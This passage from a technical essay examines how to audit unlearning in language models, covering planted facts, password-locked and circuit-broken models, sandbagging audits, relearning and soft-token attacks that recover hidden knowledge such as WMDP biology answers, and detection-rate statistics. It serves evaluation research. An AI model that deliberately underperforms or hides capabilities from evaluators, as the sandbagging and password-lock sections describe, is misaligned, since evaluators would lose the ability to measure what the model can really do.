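In the first version of the paper, the attack recovered facts from all four datasets after unlearning, including the birthdays, which suggested that unlearning hides facts rather than removing them. Then a reviewer for the machine learning conference ICLR asked about duplicate names. The name generator had produced a few names more than once, with different birth years. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates with unique pairs and ran the experiments again.

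The recovery rate for birthdays fell below 35% for models unlearned with gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) or with training on random incorrect answers. Since the original model can't score above 100%, these unlearned models scored below 35% on four-option questions. After the correction for guessing, they knew at most 13% of the birthdays. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, the third unlearning method. The results on pretrained knowledge did not change.

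Deeb and Roger don't explain why a few duplicate names made so much difference. The effect is strange because when a name appears in both the training and test parts with different years, the attacker's fine-tuning teaches the model the wrong year for the test question, which should have weakened the attack. The error was in the part of the experiment that was supposed to be certain. Any procedure for planting facts should include a check for repeated names, which takes one line of code.

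### Why the birthdays may have been easier to remove

Deeb and Roger suspect that the changes made by fine-tuning are relatively superficial and easy to reverse. A real fact appears many times in pretraining data, in different texts and alongside related facts, while a birthday learned in a short fine-tuning run may be stored so superficially that a little more training removes it. If they are right, gradient difference did remove the birthdays, and the attack's negative result was correct.

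Chew and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They compared real faces and landmarks, which the models had learned in pretraining, with invented people and landmarks, which the models learned by fine-tuning. They then unlearned both sets with NPO at the same settings. In both models they tested, accuracy on the invented items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined slowly.

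They also offer a mathematical argument. Let γ be how far the model's score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall. Under their assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge lowers the score on other knowledge by at least

μγ² ÷ (2K²) − ε₀γ ÷ K,

where K, μ and ε₀ are constants. The shape of the formula suggests how the argument runs. If the unwanted score can fall by at most K for each unit of change in the weights, the weights have to move a distance of at least γ/K. If the score on other knowledge curves downwards around the original weights, with curvature μ, a move of that length costs about half of μ times the distance squared. The last term allows for a slight slope in the other direction. The bound is above zero only when γ is larger than 2Kε₀/μ, and neural networks need not have such regular curvature, so this is a reason to expect a cost and not a guarantee of one.

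They say a developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge without losing anything, by going back to the weights from before fine-tuning, but that only holds if the fine-tuning taught the model nothing worth keeping. In Yang and Yeung's testbed, the model learns the facts to forget and the facts to keep together, so going back would lose both. The argument therefore applies more to the way most benchmarks plant facts than to planted facts in general. Chew and colleagues list eight earlier benchmarks for image-and-text models, six of which teach the model its target knowledge by fine-tuning.

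Another explanation for the low recovery rate is the choice of facts. A random birth year is unrelated to anything else the model has learned, so the model has to memorise each one separately. That might make birth years easy to delete one by one, but it might also make the relearning attack fail when they are still there. The attack only works if the forgotten facts share some mechanism of suppression. If unlearning suppressed each birth year separately, training on some would not recover the others, and the low recovery rate would be a false negative.

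The second half of this explanation looks unlikely, because the attack recovered birthdays both after RMU and from a model that Deeb and Roger had built to hide them. The first half is harder to dismiss, but the results on the years of historical events count against it. Those years are nearly as isolated as birthdays, so if isolation were the cause, the attack should have done noticeably worse on them than on biology or general knowledge. Instead, it recovered most of the lost accuracy on all three.

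Some evidence suggests that links between facts still matter. *Behemoth* cites experiments from 2024 in which researchers fine-tuned models on deeply interrelated facts. The unlearning methods either failed to remove facts that followed from the others or destroyed unrelated information. So fine-tuned facts aren't always easy to remove cleanly, and the birthdays may have been easy to remove partly because they lacked such links.

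Neither explanation has had a clean test. Chew and colleagues' invented people differ from the real faces both in being invented and in being learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger had only one fine-tuned dataset, as they acknowledge.

The two explanations suggest different fixes. If fine-tuning is the problem, the auditor should plant the facts earlier, during pretraining, or at least over a longer run mixed with ordinary text. If isolation is the problem, the auditor should plant facts that depend on each other and on things the model already knows, as hazardous knowledge does. Such facts are easier to guess, so the comparison with a model without them becomes more important.

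Planting a fact guarantees that it is present only until somebody unlearns it, after which the auditor no longer knows whether it is there. If an attack then fails to recover the fact, the attack may have missed it or the unlearning method may have removed it, so counting every failure as a miss would make the attack look weaker than it is. It is also a mistake to treat a method's success at removing planted facts as evidence that it will remove knowledge of virology. Deeb and Roger warn against this and recommend also testing unlearning methods on knowledge from pretraining.

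### Planting during pretraining

Putting planted facts in the pretraining data makes them more like real ones. *Hubble* (2025) presents a suite of models trained with chosen texts inserted into the pretraining data a known number of times, and standard models trained without the insertions for comparison. Its developers then tried unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter model with the insertions, using texts that stand in for copyrighted and private material. No method reached the target, which was for the model to match the standard one on the texts to be forgotten and keep its performance from before unlearning on everything else.

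This fits the idea that knowledge from pretraining is harder to remove, but a proper comparison would plant the same facts at the same dose, once in pretraining and once by fine-tuning, and then unlearn both. Yang and Yeung planted their facts after pretraining, in a few hundred steps, but most of the models unlearned by gradient ascent and similar methods still produced them when the prompts were reworded. How the auditor plants the facts and looks for them afterwards may matter as much as when they were planted.

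A matched pair is expensive because it requires pretraining twice. A developer who plans ahead could reduce the cost by planting invented facts in the run that produces the real model. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for privacy audits because it covers the model people will use without requiring another one to be trained. The developer could hold back a second set of invented facts as a control, and later unlearn the planted ones together with the hazardous material. If a model already exists, an auditor can only add facts after pretraining, so the doubts about the birthdays apply there too.

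## Models that hide the knowledge or keep only part of it

Failed unlearning leaves a model that hides some or all of what it knows. The controls described so far are different because the original checkpoint answers freely, and so does a model with planted facts until those facts are unlearned.

An auditor can make a positive control more like a real unlearned model by making a model that has the knowledge hide all of it, or by removing only part of it. Either way, the auditor has to establish what the model still knows without relying on the attack under test, and this gets harder as the control becomes more realistic.

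### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that perform well only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. They were studying elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability that it doesn't show by default. A new model will look safer than it is if developers fail to elicit its dangerous abilities during testing. An unlearning audit can likewise fail to elicit knowledge that the model still has.

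They made a locked model in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a capable model on a task and collect its answers.
2. Fine-tune a much weaker model to imitate the capable one, and collect its worse answers.
3. Train a fresh copy of the capable model on both sets. When the password appears at the start and end of the prompt, the copy learns to give the good answer. Otherwise it learns to give the weak one.

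For programming problems, the capable model was a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model and the weak one was Pythia-1B. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a string of chess moves or the word "Fluuuu", so the model had to learn the exact phrase.

Anyone with the password to a password-locked model can confirm that the ability is there and measure it without attacking the model, which isn't possible with an unlearned model. The score without the password is an attack's starting point, and the score with it is the most the attack should recover.

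Greenblatt and colleagues simulated an audit by fine-tuning the locked models, without the password, on correct answers to problems kept out of the locking stage. On tasks with long written answers, one correct example was often enough to bring back most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions of MMLU took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution gives the model more information than a single letter does and is harder to memorise. Unlearning audits mostly use multiple-choice questions, so a relearning attack with only a handful of them may fail because it is too small.

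Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too. A model locked on both programming and mathematics improved at both after training on either, even when each subject had its own password. On MMLU, this transfer varied by subject. Deeb and Roger's relearning test depends on this kind of transfer.

### Where the fine-tuning failed

Locked models are most useful for finding out when an attack stops working, and Greenblatt and colleagues found several such conditions.

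In one task, the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Training on reference explanations never brought it up to the level it reached with the password, however many examples it had, but training on explanations from the capable model itself did. The locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well, so correct examples may not be enough if their style is hard for the model to imitate.

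Training on poor answers recovered less: when the answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what it could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and that their own result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such a test. Unlearning auditors could face the same problem, because few people can write expert answers about dangerous biology and those who can may not want to.

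They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones but no correct examples. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on the best 64 attempts and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability when the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start from. Results were worse for a model that imitated Pythia-1B at mathematics, because it got so few problems right that there was little to reward. Models that produced random tokens when locked never recovered, although their hidden ability was intact.

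Greenblatt and colleagues added most of their locks by fine-tuning, which may produce only shallow changes, so they also trained small models (18 million parameters) from scratch in a locked state, on the task of applying a chain of simple functions to four digits. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned the task first and were locked later. An attack's success rate on fine-tuned locks therefore probably overestimates how often it would recover knowledge that a model has hidden more deeply.

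Fine-tuning weakened some locks even when the training answers contained nothing useful to learn. In two of the four main tasks, training on the weak answers slightly raised the model's score. The effect was small compared with that of good examples, but it could make a weak attack look slightly more effective than it is.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models seem a poor fit for testing attacks that work through prompts, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist such attacks. A password-locked model is thus a reasonable positive control for relearning attacks but a doubtful one for extraction attacks. Unlike a model unlearned with RMU, it also hides an ability it has just practised, and hides it behind a simple rule about a phrase.

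### What later work on elicitation adds

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team fine-tuned five models, some of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed on tests) under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify which ones did. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden performance. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently did, but it sometimes raised the scores of the other models too, so a higher score alone did not show that a model had been sandbagging.

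*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) looks for individual attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between positions in the text, and intervenes on them to reveal the hidden ability. It tests this on models instructed to do badly and on two trained models from Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). One is password-locked, and the other is "circuit-broken", meaning that its training disrupted its internal activations on chosen inputs. RMU does much the same, so the circuit-broken model is the closer stand-in for an unlearned model. Even here, ordinary fine-tuning on a few correct answers remains a strong baseline.

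### A model that cannot have lost the facts

Deeb and Roger built a control that looks more like unlearning. They worried that their relearning attack might work only when a model hides a whole topic, such as all birthdays, and fail when it hides only certain people's birthdays.

They first froze the second half of the model's layers and trained the first half on their invented birthdays until the model reached 98% accuracy. They then froze the first half and ran gradient difference on the second. The retain set consisted of other invented birthdays, so the model had to hide some people's birth years while still giving others'.

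Unlearning lowered accuracy on the birthdays to forget to 35%, while accuracy on the birthdays to keep was 82%. The relearning attack quickly raised accuracy on the birthdays to forget back to 83%. Corrected for guessing, accuracy on those birthdays was 97% before unlearning, 13% after it, and 77% after the attack.

The birthdays were still in the model because unlearning did not change the layers that had learned them. If the attack had failed, the auditor could therefore have counted the failure as a miss.

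This is still only one model, and the knowledge was hidden in one known half of it. Deeb and Roger expect that their attack might fail if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

### A blind panel of models with known contents

Yang and Yeung had a much larger set of controls. For each of the 45 combinations of model and seed in their testbed, they assembled a panel of models whose contents they knew and ran a blind screening test on it, using the wordings they had kept sealed.

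The screen is their ranking test, which flags a model if its losses on the forgotten facts are suspiciously low compared with its losses on facts it was never taught. The panel included the planted model before any unlearning, the matched reference, and two models that still held everything but concealed it. One had a suppressor on its output that made the forbidden answers much less likely. The other was a router that sent questions about the forgotten subjects to a clean copy from before planting and all other questions to the planted model.

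| Model in the panel | Holds the facts? | Flagged by the single screen |
|---|---|---|
| Planted model, no unlearning | Yes | 45 of 45 |
| Router | Yes | 35 of 45 |
| Planted model with suppressed answers | Yes | 17 of 45 |
| Retrained reference | No | 1 of 45 |

The first three models hold the same facts in full, but the screen's detection power is 100% on one, 78% on another and 38% on the third. An auditor who measured it only on the planted model would have reported 100% power. The false-negative rate depends on how a model hides the knowledge as well as on how much it has.

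The suppressed models passed the screen so often because it flags only losses that are too low. Suppression makes the loss on a forbidden answer too high, which the screen counts as very thorough forgetting.

The screen detected most of the routers through a side effect. On the forgotten facts, a router behaves exactly like the clean copy, so its loss is the same as before planting. On the never-taught facts, it behaves like the planted model, whose losses have drifted because of the extra training. The screen detected this mismatch rather than the facts themselves, so it could miss a model that has the same knowledge but hides it without creating a mismatch.

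Yang and Yeung's full battery adds further checks. The most important tests whether the loss on the forgotten facts is close to the reference's, not just whether it is high, and it catches most of the models that look too forgetful. The full battery missed 12 of the 45 suppressed models, against 28 for the screen alone, so detection power on these models rose from 38% to 73%. Most of the 12 were Qwen and OLMo models. Retrained Qwen copies differ so much that the battery's range of normal losses has to be wide, and the losses on suppressed answers sometimes fell inside it. These counts come from 45 related models, and their uncertainty belongs with the calculation of the false-negative rate.

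The tests in this battery only query the model. According to Yang and Yeung, a suppressed model relearns the facts instantly, so catching the remaining cases would require a relearning attack or access to the weights. The battery's 73% does not measure the power of a relearning attack.

The panel also included a model whose entries for the words that make up the facts had been wiped. The tests rejected it almost everywhere, because the wiping also damaged the facts the model was supposed to keep. An auditor shouldn't count these rejections as detections, because rejecting a model for being damaged doesn't show that it retains any of the knowledge.

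### Controls that keep part of the knowledge

Real unlearning will often leave a model with only part of the knowledge, and an attack that finds the knowledge when all of it is there may miss it when only a third remains. To measure this, the auditor needs controls that keep different amounts of the knowledge.

The simplest way to make such models is to average weights. Yang and Yeung mixed the weights of the planted model with those of the reference, with the reference making up a quarter, a half or three quarters of the mixture. The screen accepted more of the mixtures as the reference's share grew. They don't report the acceptance rate at each share, which an auditor would want.

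When an auditor mixes a model's weights with those of the reference, the auditor chooses each one's share and so knows it without running an attack. But a mixture with half of the model's weights may not keep half of its knowledge. It might give every planted answer until the reference's share reaches 60% and none after that. The auditor still has to measure what each mixture can do, for example through its loss on wordings that weren't used in training.

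Another way is to unlearn the same model at increasing strength. Deeb and Roger did this with RMU on the years of historical events, using weights from 0 to 1,000 for the penalty that protects the model's other abilities. As the penalty got weaker, accuracy on the years fell, and accuracy on the retain set eventually fell too. But even when unlearning was so strong that the model scored 25% on the retain set, the same as guessing, the relearning attack brought accuracy on the years back to a high level. Stronger unlearning had hidden about the same knowledge more thoroughly, rather than removing more of it. If an auditor had used unlearning strength as a measure of how much knowledge was retained, the resulting curve would have been badly wrong.

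Yang and Yeung's 820 models were also unlearned to different strengths. One method works out how learning the forget set changes the weights and subtracts 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times that change. Passing the screen doesn't make a model a negative control, because only 28% of the 322 models that passed treated the forgotten facts like never-taught ones to within the normal noise between retrained copies. The median gap was 1.93 nats, a factor of about seven in the probability of the true text, and could reflect either leftover knowledge or excessive forgetting.

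### Facts that faded

Knowledge can also become hard to reach without anybody trying to remove it. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught models 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, then continued training them on Wikipedia text that did not contain the pairs. The models got worse at recalling the pairs. GPT-2 Medium, a small open model, could still give 42 of 100 target addresses when asked directly.

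In their recovery attack, the attacker supplies no real addresses. The attacker asks the model for the addresses of a list of people, keeps the 50 answers that the model rates as most probable, and briefly fine-tunes the model on them. This raised the score on the 100 targets from 42% to 63%. When the list contained only invented people, the score still rose to 57%, even though no correct target address appeared in the training examples.

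They then applied the same changes to a matched model trained the same way but without the target addresses. It scored 13% both before and after. It gets some right because the names come from the addresses themselves, so a good guess at the format is sometimes correct. The gain therefore depended on the model having once learned the addresses, and the faded model works as a positive control whose knowledge can be partly recovered.

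In other versions of the experiment, the attack recovered almost nothing. When the addresses were random strings unrelated to the names, direct recall fell from 95% to 1% after the Wikipedia training. The attack raised it to only 2% in a three-round version and left it at 1% in the standard one. The attack also had almost no effect on models unlearned with NPO. A mildly unlearned model went from 71% to 71.3%, and a strongly unlearned one stayed at 32%.

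### The detection curve

Engineers who inspect metal for cracks have a standard way to measure how detection depends on flaw size. They run the inspection on many flaws of known size, record each as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve that gives the probability of detection at each size. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) is the handbook on the subject. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) refers to it, sets out the statistics for hit-or-miss results, and uses aₚ for the flaw size that an inspection detects with probability p. Inspectors quote the 90% point (p = 0.9) with an upper confidence bound because they estimate it from a limited number of flaws.

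An audit can borrow this directly by putting the share of knowledge retained in place of the size of the crack. One convenient formula is the logistic curve,

P(r) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s (r − m))),

where r is the share of the original's knowledge that the control still holds, P(r) is the probability that the battery succeeds, m is the midpoint, at which the battery succeeds half the time, and s is the slope. The handbook on damage tolerance that AFGROW hosts says the Air Force generally uses a closely related curve, based on the normal distribution and the logarithm of crack size, and that engineers often use the logistic one too because the two are practically indistinguishable.

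Take an invented battery with its midpoint at m = 0.4 and a slope of s = 6. To find the 90% point, set P(r) to 0.9 and solve for r:

r = m + ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ s = 0.4 + 2.197 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.77.

| Share of the knowledge retained | Probability that the battery succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 1 | 97% |

This battery has a detection power of 97% on the original checkpoint, but it reaches 90% power only against models that keep at least 77% of the knowledge. It misses a model that keeps a fifth of the knowledge about three times in four. If unlearned models that still hold something tend to keep between 0 and 30% of the knowledge, spread evenly over that range, the battery's average detection power on them is 19%, and a null result from it is about as informative as one from the weak battery in the earlier example.

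Whether a leftover 30% matters depends on what it includes. A third of the answers to a biology benchmark may be of little use to anybody, or may include the one step that a person couldn't work out alone. The curve shows a developer which amounts of leftover knowledge the audit could detect, but not how useful that knowledge would be.

The fitted curve's value at r = 0 should match the battery's false-positive rate. The invented curve puts it at 8%, so if the battery succeeded on 30% of models that never had the knowledge, the curve would have the wrong shape. The curve also hides differences between individual cases. ASTM cautions that being able to detect a flaw of one size with a given probability does not guarantee finding a larger one.

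A single curve may also combine models that don't belong together. The planted, routed and suppressed models in Yang and Yeung's panel would all sit at r = 1, where the screen's power was 100%, 78% and 38% respectively. An auditor should fit a separate curve for each way of hiding or removing the knowledge, or at least mark the points differently on a shared curve. The same problem arises at r = 0.5, which could describe both a model that remembers half the facts perfectly and one that remembers every fact vaguely. An attack that needs only a few clear answers would find the knowledge far more easily in the first model.

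This takes a lot of models. A rule of thumb among inspectors is to use at least 60 flaws to fit a curve to hit-or-miss data, and in an audit each flaw would be a separate model.

### When a failed attack counts as a miss

The main difference between cracks and knowledge is that an engineer can make a crack of known size, or cut the metal open afterwards and measure it. An auditor who has partially unlearned a model can't tell from the weights how much knowledge is left. Using attacks to find out makes the measurement circular. If the auditor counts a model as holding the knowledge only when some attack in the battery succeeds, the battery's detection power is 100% by definition. If the auditor counts every unlearned model as still holding the knowledge, each correct null result is counted as a miss, and the estimated power is too low.

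A partially unlearned model therefore counts as a positive control only if something other than the attack under test shows that knowledge remains.

For some of the controls in this section, the way they were built is evidence that the knowledge is still there. A password-locked model shows its hidden ability when given the password. Deeb and Roger's frozen layers kept the birthdays regardless of changes to the rest of the network. In Yang and Yeung's suppressed models, the planted weights remain unchanged behind the suppressed output. We can therefore reliably label these models as still having the knowledge, although it was hidden artificially.

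When a model has gone through real unlearning, the evidence that it still has the knowledge usually has to come from a different attack than the one being tested. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples brought the RMU version of Zephyr-7B back to nearly its old score, so Łucki and colleagues could count GCG's failure on the same model as a miss. They couldn't use the same result to estimate how often fine-tuning succeeds. Using fine-tuning to choose the positive controls also biases the set, because it leaves out any model whose knowledge fine-tuning can't reach. Other attacks may well struggle with those models for the same reason, in which case the measured power of those attacks will be too high.

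When testing the controls, an auditor can also use information that would not be available in the real audit. For example, one attack by Łucki and colleagues compares activations with the original checkpoint, and Yang and Yeung asked about the forgotten facts in wordings that the unlearning never touched.

Without such evidence, a null result is hard to interpret, as with the random addresses in *Sleeping Secrets*. The models had learned the addresses, since direct recall was 95%. After the Wikipedia training, recall was 1% and the attack found almost nothing. The later training may have overwritten the addresses, in which case the null result is correct. Or the addresses may still be there, and the attack may have missed them because it depends on the model producing plausible examples for itself, which is hard when the addresses follow no pattern. Li, Chen and colleagues say that low recall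 shows neither that a model has deleted an association nor that it has kept it intact.

In the same study, the attack raised recall of addresses from outside the Enron company only from 46% to 46.7%, but a stronger attack, fine-tuning on 50 genuine pairs from the same data, raised it to 80.7%. Some of that gain may be knowledge that the weaker attack missed, and some may come from the model learning the pattern of the addresses from the 50 examples. Separating the two would require fine-tuning a model that never saw the targets on the same 50 pairs. The study reports no such stronger attack on the random addresses.

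A partially unlearned model should be labeled "undetermined" if the attack battery fails and no independent evidence shows whether the knowledge is still there. Suppose an auditor has 100 partially unlearned models. The battery recovers the knowledge in 40, independent evidence shows that it missed the knowledge in another 30, and the last 30 are undetermined. If those 30 have lost the knowledge, the battery found it in 40 of the 70 models that still hold it, a detection power of 57%. If all 30 still hold it, the detection power is 40%. An auditor who leaves them out without saying so would report only the higher figure.

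## Negative controls: telling recovery from teaching

An attack that succeeds on every model has a detection power of 100%, but it would also "find" virology in a model that never learned any. Most real attacks are less extreme, but lowering the score that counts as a recovery raises both their detection power and their false-positive rate. A high detection power reported without a false-positive rate might therefore come from a good attack or from a lenient threshold.

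The likelihood ratio of a success is detection power divided by the false-positive rate. Suppose a battery of recovery attacks succeeds on 95% of models that hold the knowledge and on 90% of models that don't. The ratio is 1.06, so a success raises the probability that a model holds the knowledge from 50% to only 51%. A null result from the same battery is rare, and it only halves the odds that the model holds the knowledge.

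### An attack that works on every model

A language model first turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. An ordinary prompt attack can use only the vectors of real tokens. In a soft-token attack, the attacker adds a few extra vectors to the prompt and adjusts their numbers freely until the model produces a chosen text. The attacker needs access to the weights but doesn't change them.

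Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested soft token attacks as an audit on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They reasoned that if unlearning had worked, extracting the forgotten answers should take more soft tokens with the unlearned model than with the model that still held them. They gave each attempt up to 3,000 optimisation steps and doubled the number of soft tokens whenever an attempt failed.

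| Average soft tokens needed per TOFU answer | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Model never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Model fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Seven unlearned versions | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

The first row shows that a perfect unlearning method would have got the same result as the seven tested. Without that row, the auditor would conclude that all seven had failed, because the attack got the answers from the unlearned models as easily as from the fine-tuned one. The methods may well have failed, since other work has broken several of them by rephrasing the questions, but this attack can't show it.

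No difference between any two models was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that they are equal, because the number of tokens varied widely between answers (standard deviations above 3). Chen and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. They generated strings of random characters, which no model could have seen in training, and optimised soft tokens to produce them. One soft token was enough for a string of 150 characters, longer than any text in TOFU, and ten produced more than 400 characters. Some runs failed, but no string needed more than ten restarts.

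They drew the characters from a set of 94, so 150 of them contain 150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 980 bits of information. Those bits can't have come from the model, so they must have come from the soft token. A single soft token in these models is a list of 4,096 numbers, which is plenty of room for them. The optimisation also needs the target text in advance. Chen and colleagues compare the attack to prompt tuning, which trains a model by adjusting only a few added vectors. In effect, the auditor trains a very small add-on to output the answer, then concludes that the model knew it.

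### What an attack can teach

Optimising an attack on some questions and testing it on others, as relearning attacks already do, only partly separates recovery from teaching, because the attack can still teach the model something that helps with the test questions.

Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it had never seen TOFU's 200 authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about those authors, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on held-back questions, which they describe as being about different authors. Its accuracy on these rose significantly. They attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the benchmark, meaning patterns that the questions share even though the facts are unrelated. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably have called it recovered knowledge.

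They suspect prompts of the same thing. The optimised prefix with which Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model to 53.9% on the WMDP biology questions had 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of about 32,000. Feng and colleagues compare what such a prefix could carry with what the answers would need:

answers: 1,300 questions × log₂ 4 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

prefix: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 bits ≈ 1,500 bits

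Here 0.55 is roughly the accuracy that the attack reached. On these figures, the prefix could in principle be an answer key.

The first figure is too high, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of the answers right without help. Information theory gives the least information that can lift a guesser to accuracy p on four-option questions. Per question, it is

2 − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 3 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

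At p = 0.539 this comes to 0.27 bits per question, or about 350 bits for all 1,273 questions. An answer key of that size would use less than a quarter of the prefix's capacity, although no real model could decode a key compressed that tightly.

A prefix with room for an answer key doesn't necessarily contain one. Łucki and colleagues optimised theirs on fewer than ten questions, so the search didn't reward encoding the answers to the other 1,260 or so. If those answers came from the unlearned model's own weights, the attack recovered knowledge that was still there. The main outside source was the original checkpoint, because the prefix was optimised to imitate its activations. Some information may have leaked from the checkpoint into the prefix, but the bit count can't show how much.

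Feng and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then optimising a prefix on that model using seven of the questions. When they put the prefix in front of the questions for the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on them, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They suggest that the prefix injected knowledge of the answers. However, the original model is a poor negative control, because its pretraining data presumably included plenty of biology. The prefix may have brought out knowledge the model already had, or made it better at choosing between options.

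The last possibility is serious for this benchmark. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. Three language models that were shown only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. An attack that taught an unlearned model to prefer long answers could raise its score from 30% to 46% without adding or recovering any facts about viruses.

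Łucki and colleagues' prefix may have worked partly like this. The RMU model scored 53.9% with the prefix when choosing a letter, but only 26.3% when Feng and colleagues judged its written answers, though writing out an answer is also harder.

Even false information can raise the score. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be wrong, hoping to make dangerous knowledge harder to acquire. Their WMDP scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the papers attuned the models to biology, which let them exploit clues in the questions.

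Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors report an "injection budget", an estimate of how much information each attack could put into the model. The bit count above shows how loose such an estimate can be. Auditors can measure what an attack teaches by running it on a model that never had the knowledge, without needing a theory of how the teaching works.

### Models that never had the knowledge

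The best negative control is the retrained reference. It is easy to build for planted facts, but for hazardous knowledge it requires filtering the pretraining data.

O'Brien and colleagues did this for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of 6,178 technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents. They then trained the filtered models and a matching unfiltered model on 550 billion tokens each.

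On all the WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the most heavily filtered one 39.9%. O'Brien and colleagues then dropped the 405 questions that three language models all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the filtered one 35.4%. A model trained on almost no text about the subject therefore scored about ten points above chance.

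To see how much teaching the filtered models needed, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 24,453 scientific papers, including the papers behind the benchmark's questions. The training ran for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout and did better than models protected only after pretraining. They were less robust to attacks that optimise the model's internal activations. These attacks were "surprisingly effective" when the models chose between options, but failed when the models had to rate each answer separately. The researchers suspect the attacks taught a general way of answering multiple-choice questions. An auditor who used these attacks without a negative control would report knowledge in models that had hardly any.

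Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which has nothing to do with dangerous biology, gave the cleanest comparison. It didn't change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, but it quickly restored the scores of models that had been trained on the biology and then put through circuit breaking. Since the attack gained nothing on the filtered models, which were the negative control, nearly all of its gain on the other models must have been recovery.

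Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got a very different figure for how much teaching a filtered model needs. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on a corpus from which they had removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of the total. Then they counted the tokens of medical papers needed to bring each model's loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model.

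| Model with 1 billion parameters | Tokens of medical text needed |
|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.10 million |
| Filtered, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtered word by word instead of by document | 0.23 million |
| Filtered, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression here means that, after every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents.

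The filtered model caught up after reading the equivalent of 0.0005% of its pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues' models were still resisting at 0.055%, over a hundred times as much. The difference probably comes mostly from what the studies measured. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but to answer a question about a particular virus it has to know the relevant fact. The models also differ in size and in how thoroughly their data was filtered. An auditor therefore can't use a figure from one of these studies to predict how much fine-tuning a model that lacks the knowledge will need in another setting.

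Glarou and Jaggi's results also show why relearning speed is hard to interpret. The suppressed model needed 20 times as much medical text as the filtered one, although neither had learned from the removed documents during pretraining. Suppression had made the knowledge harder to learn. If a hidden fact can be obstructed in the same way, an unlearned model may still hold the fact but relearn it as slowly as a model that never had it, or more slowly.

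Models trained on filtered data are imperfect negative controls. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98% of the relevant papers in a labelled test set, so some hazardous text probably got through. Between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged in testing were harmless, so the filtered model is also missing much ordinary biology. A model that lacked only the hazardous part might gain more from an attack, in which case using the filtered model will underestimate the false-positive rate.

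Pretraining each of these models also took a lot of compute, about five days on 128 high-end GPUs. The researchers have released them, along with the unfiltered twin, so anyone can unlearn the twin and use the filtered models as negative controls. But they are controls only for that twin, so an audit of Zephyr-7B would need a filtered Zephyr, which doesn't exist.

### Recovery as the gain beyond the control's

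With a negative control N, an unlearned model U and an attack A, the recovery is what the attack gains on U beyond what it gains on N:

recovery = [score of A(U) − score of U] − [score of A(N) − score of N].

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models scored badly only because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned a filtered model and the unfiltered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that mentioned the listed biology terms. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model gained 2.07 points and the filtered one 1.96. Without the filtered model as a negative control, an auditor might have mistaken the unfiltered model's gain for hidden knowledge. The two gains differ by only 0.1 points, so practically all of the improvement came from practice with the format.

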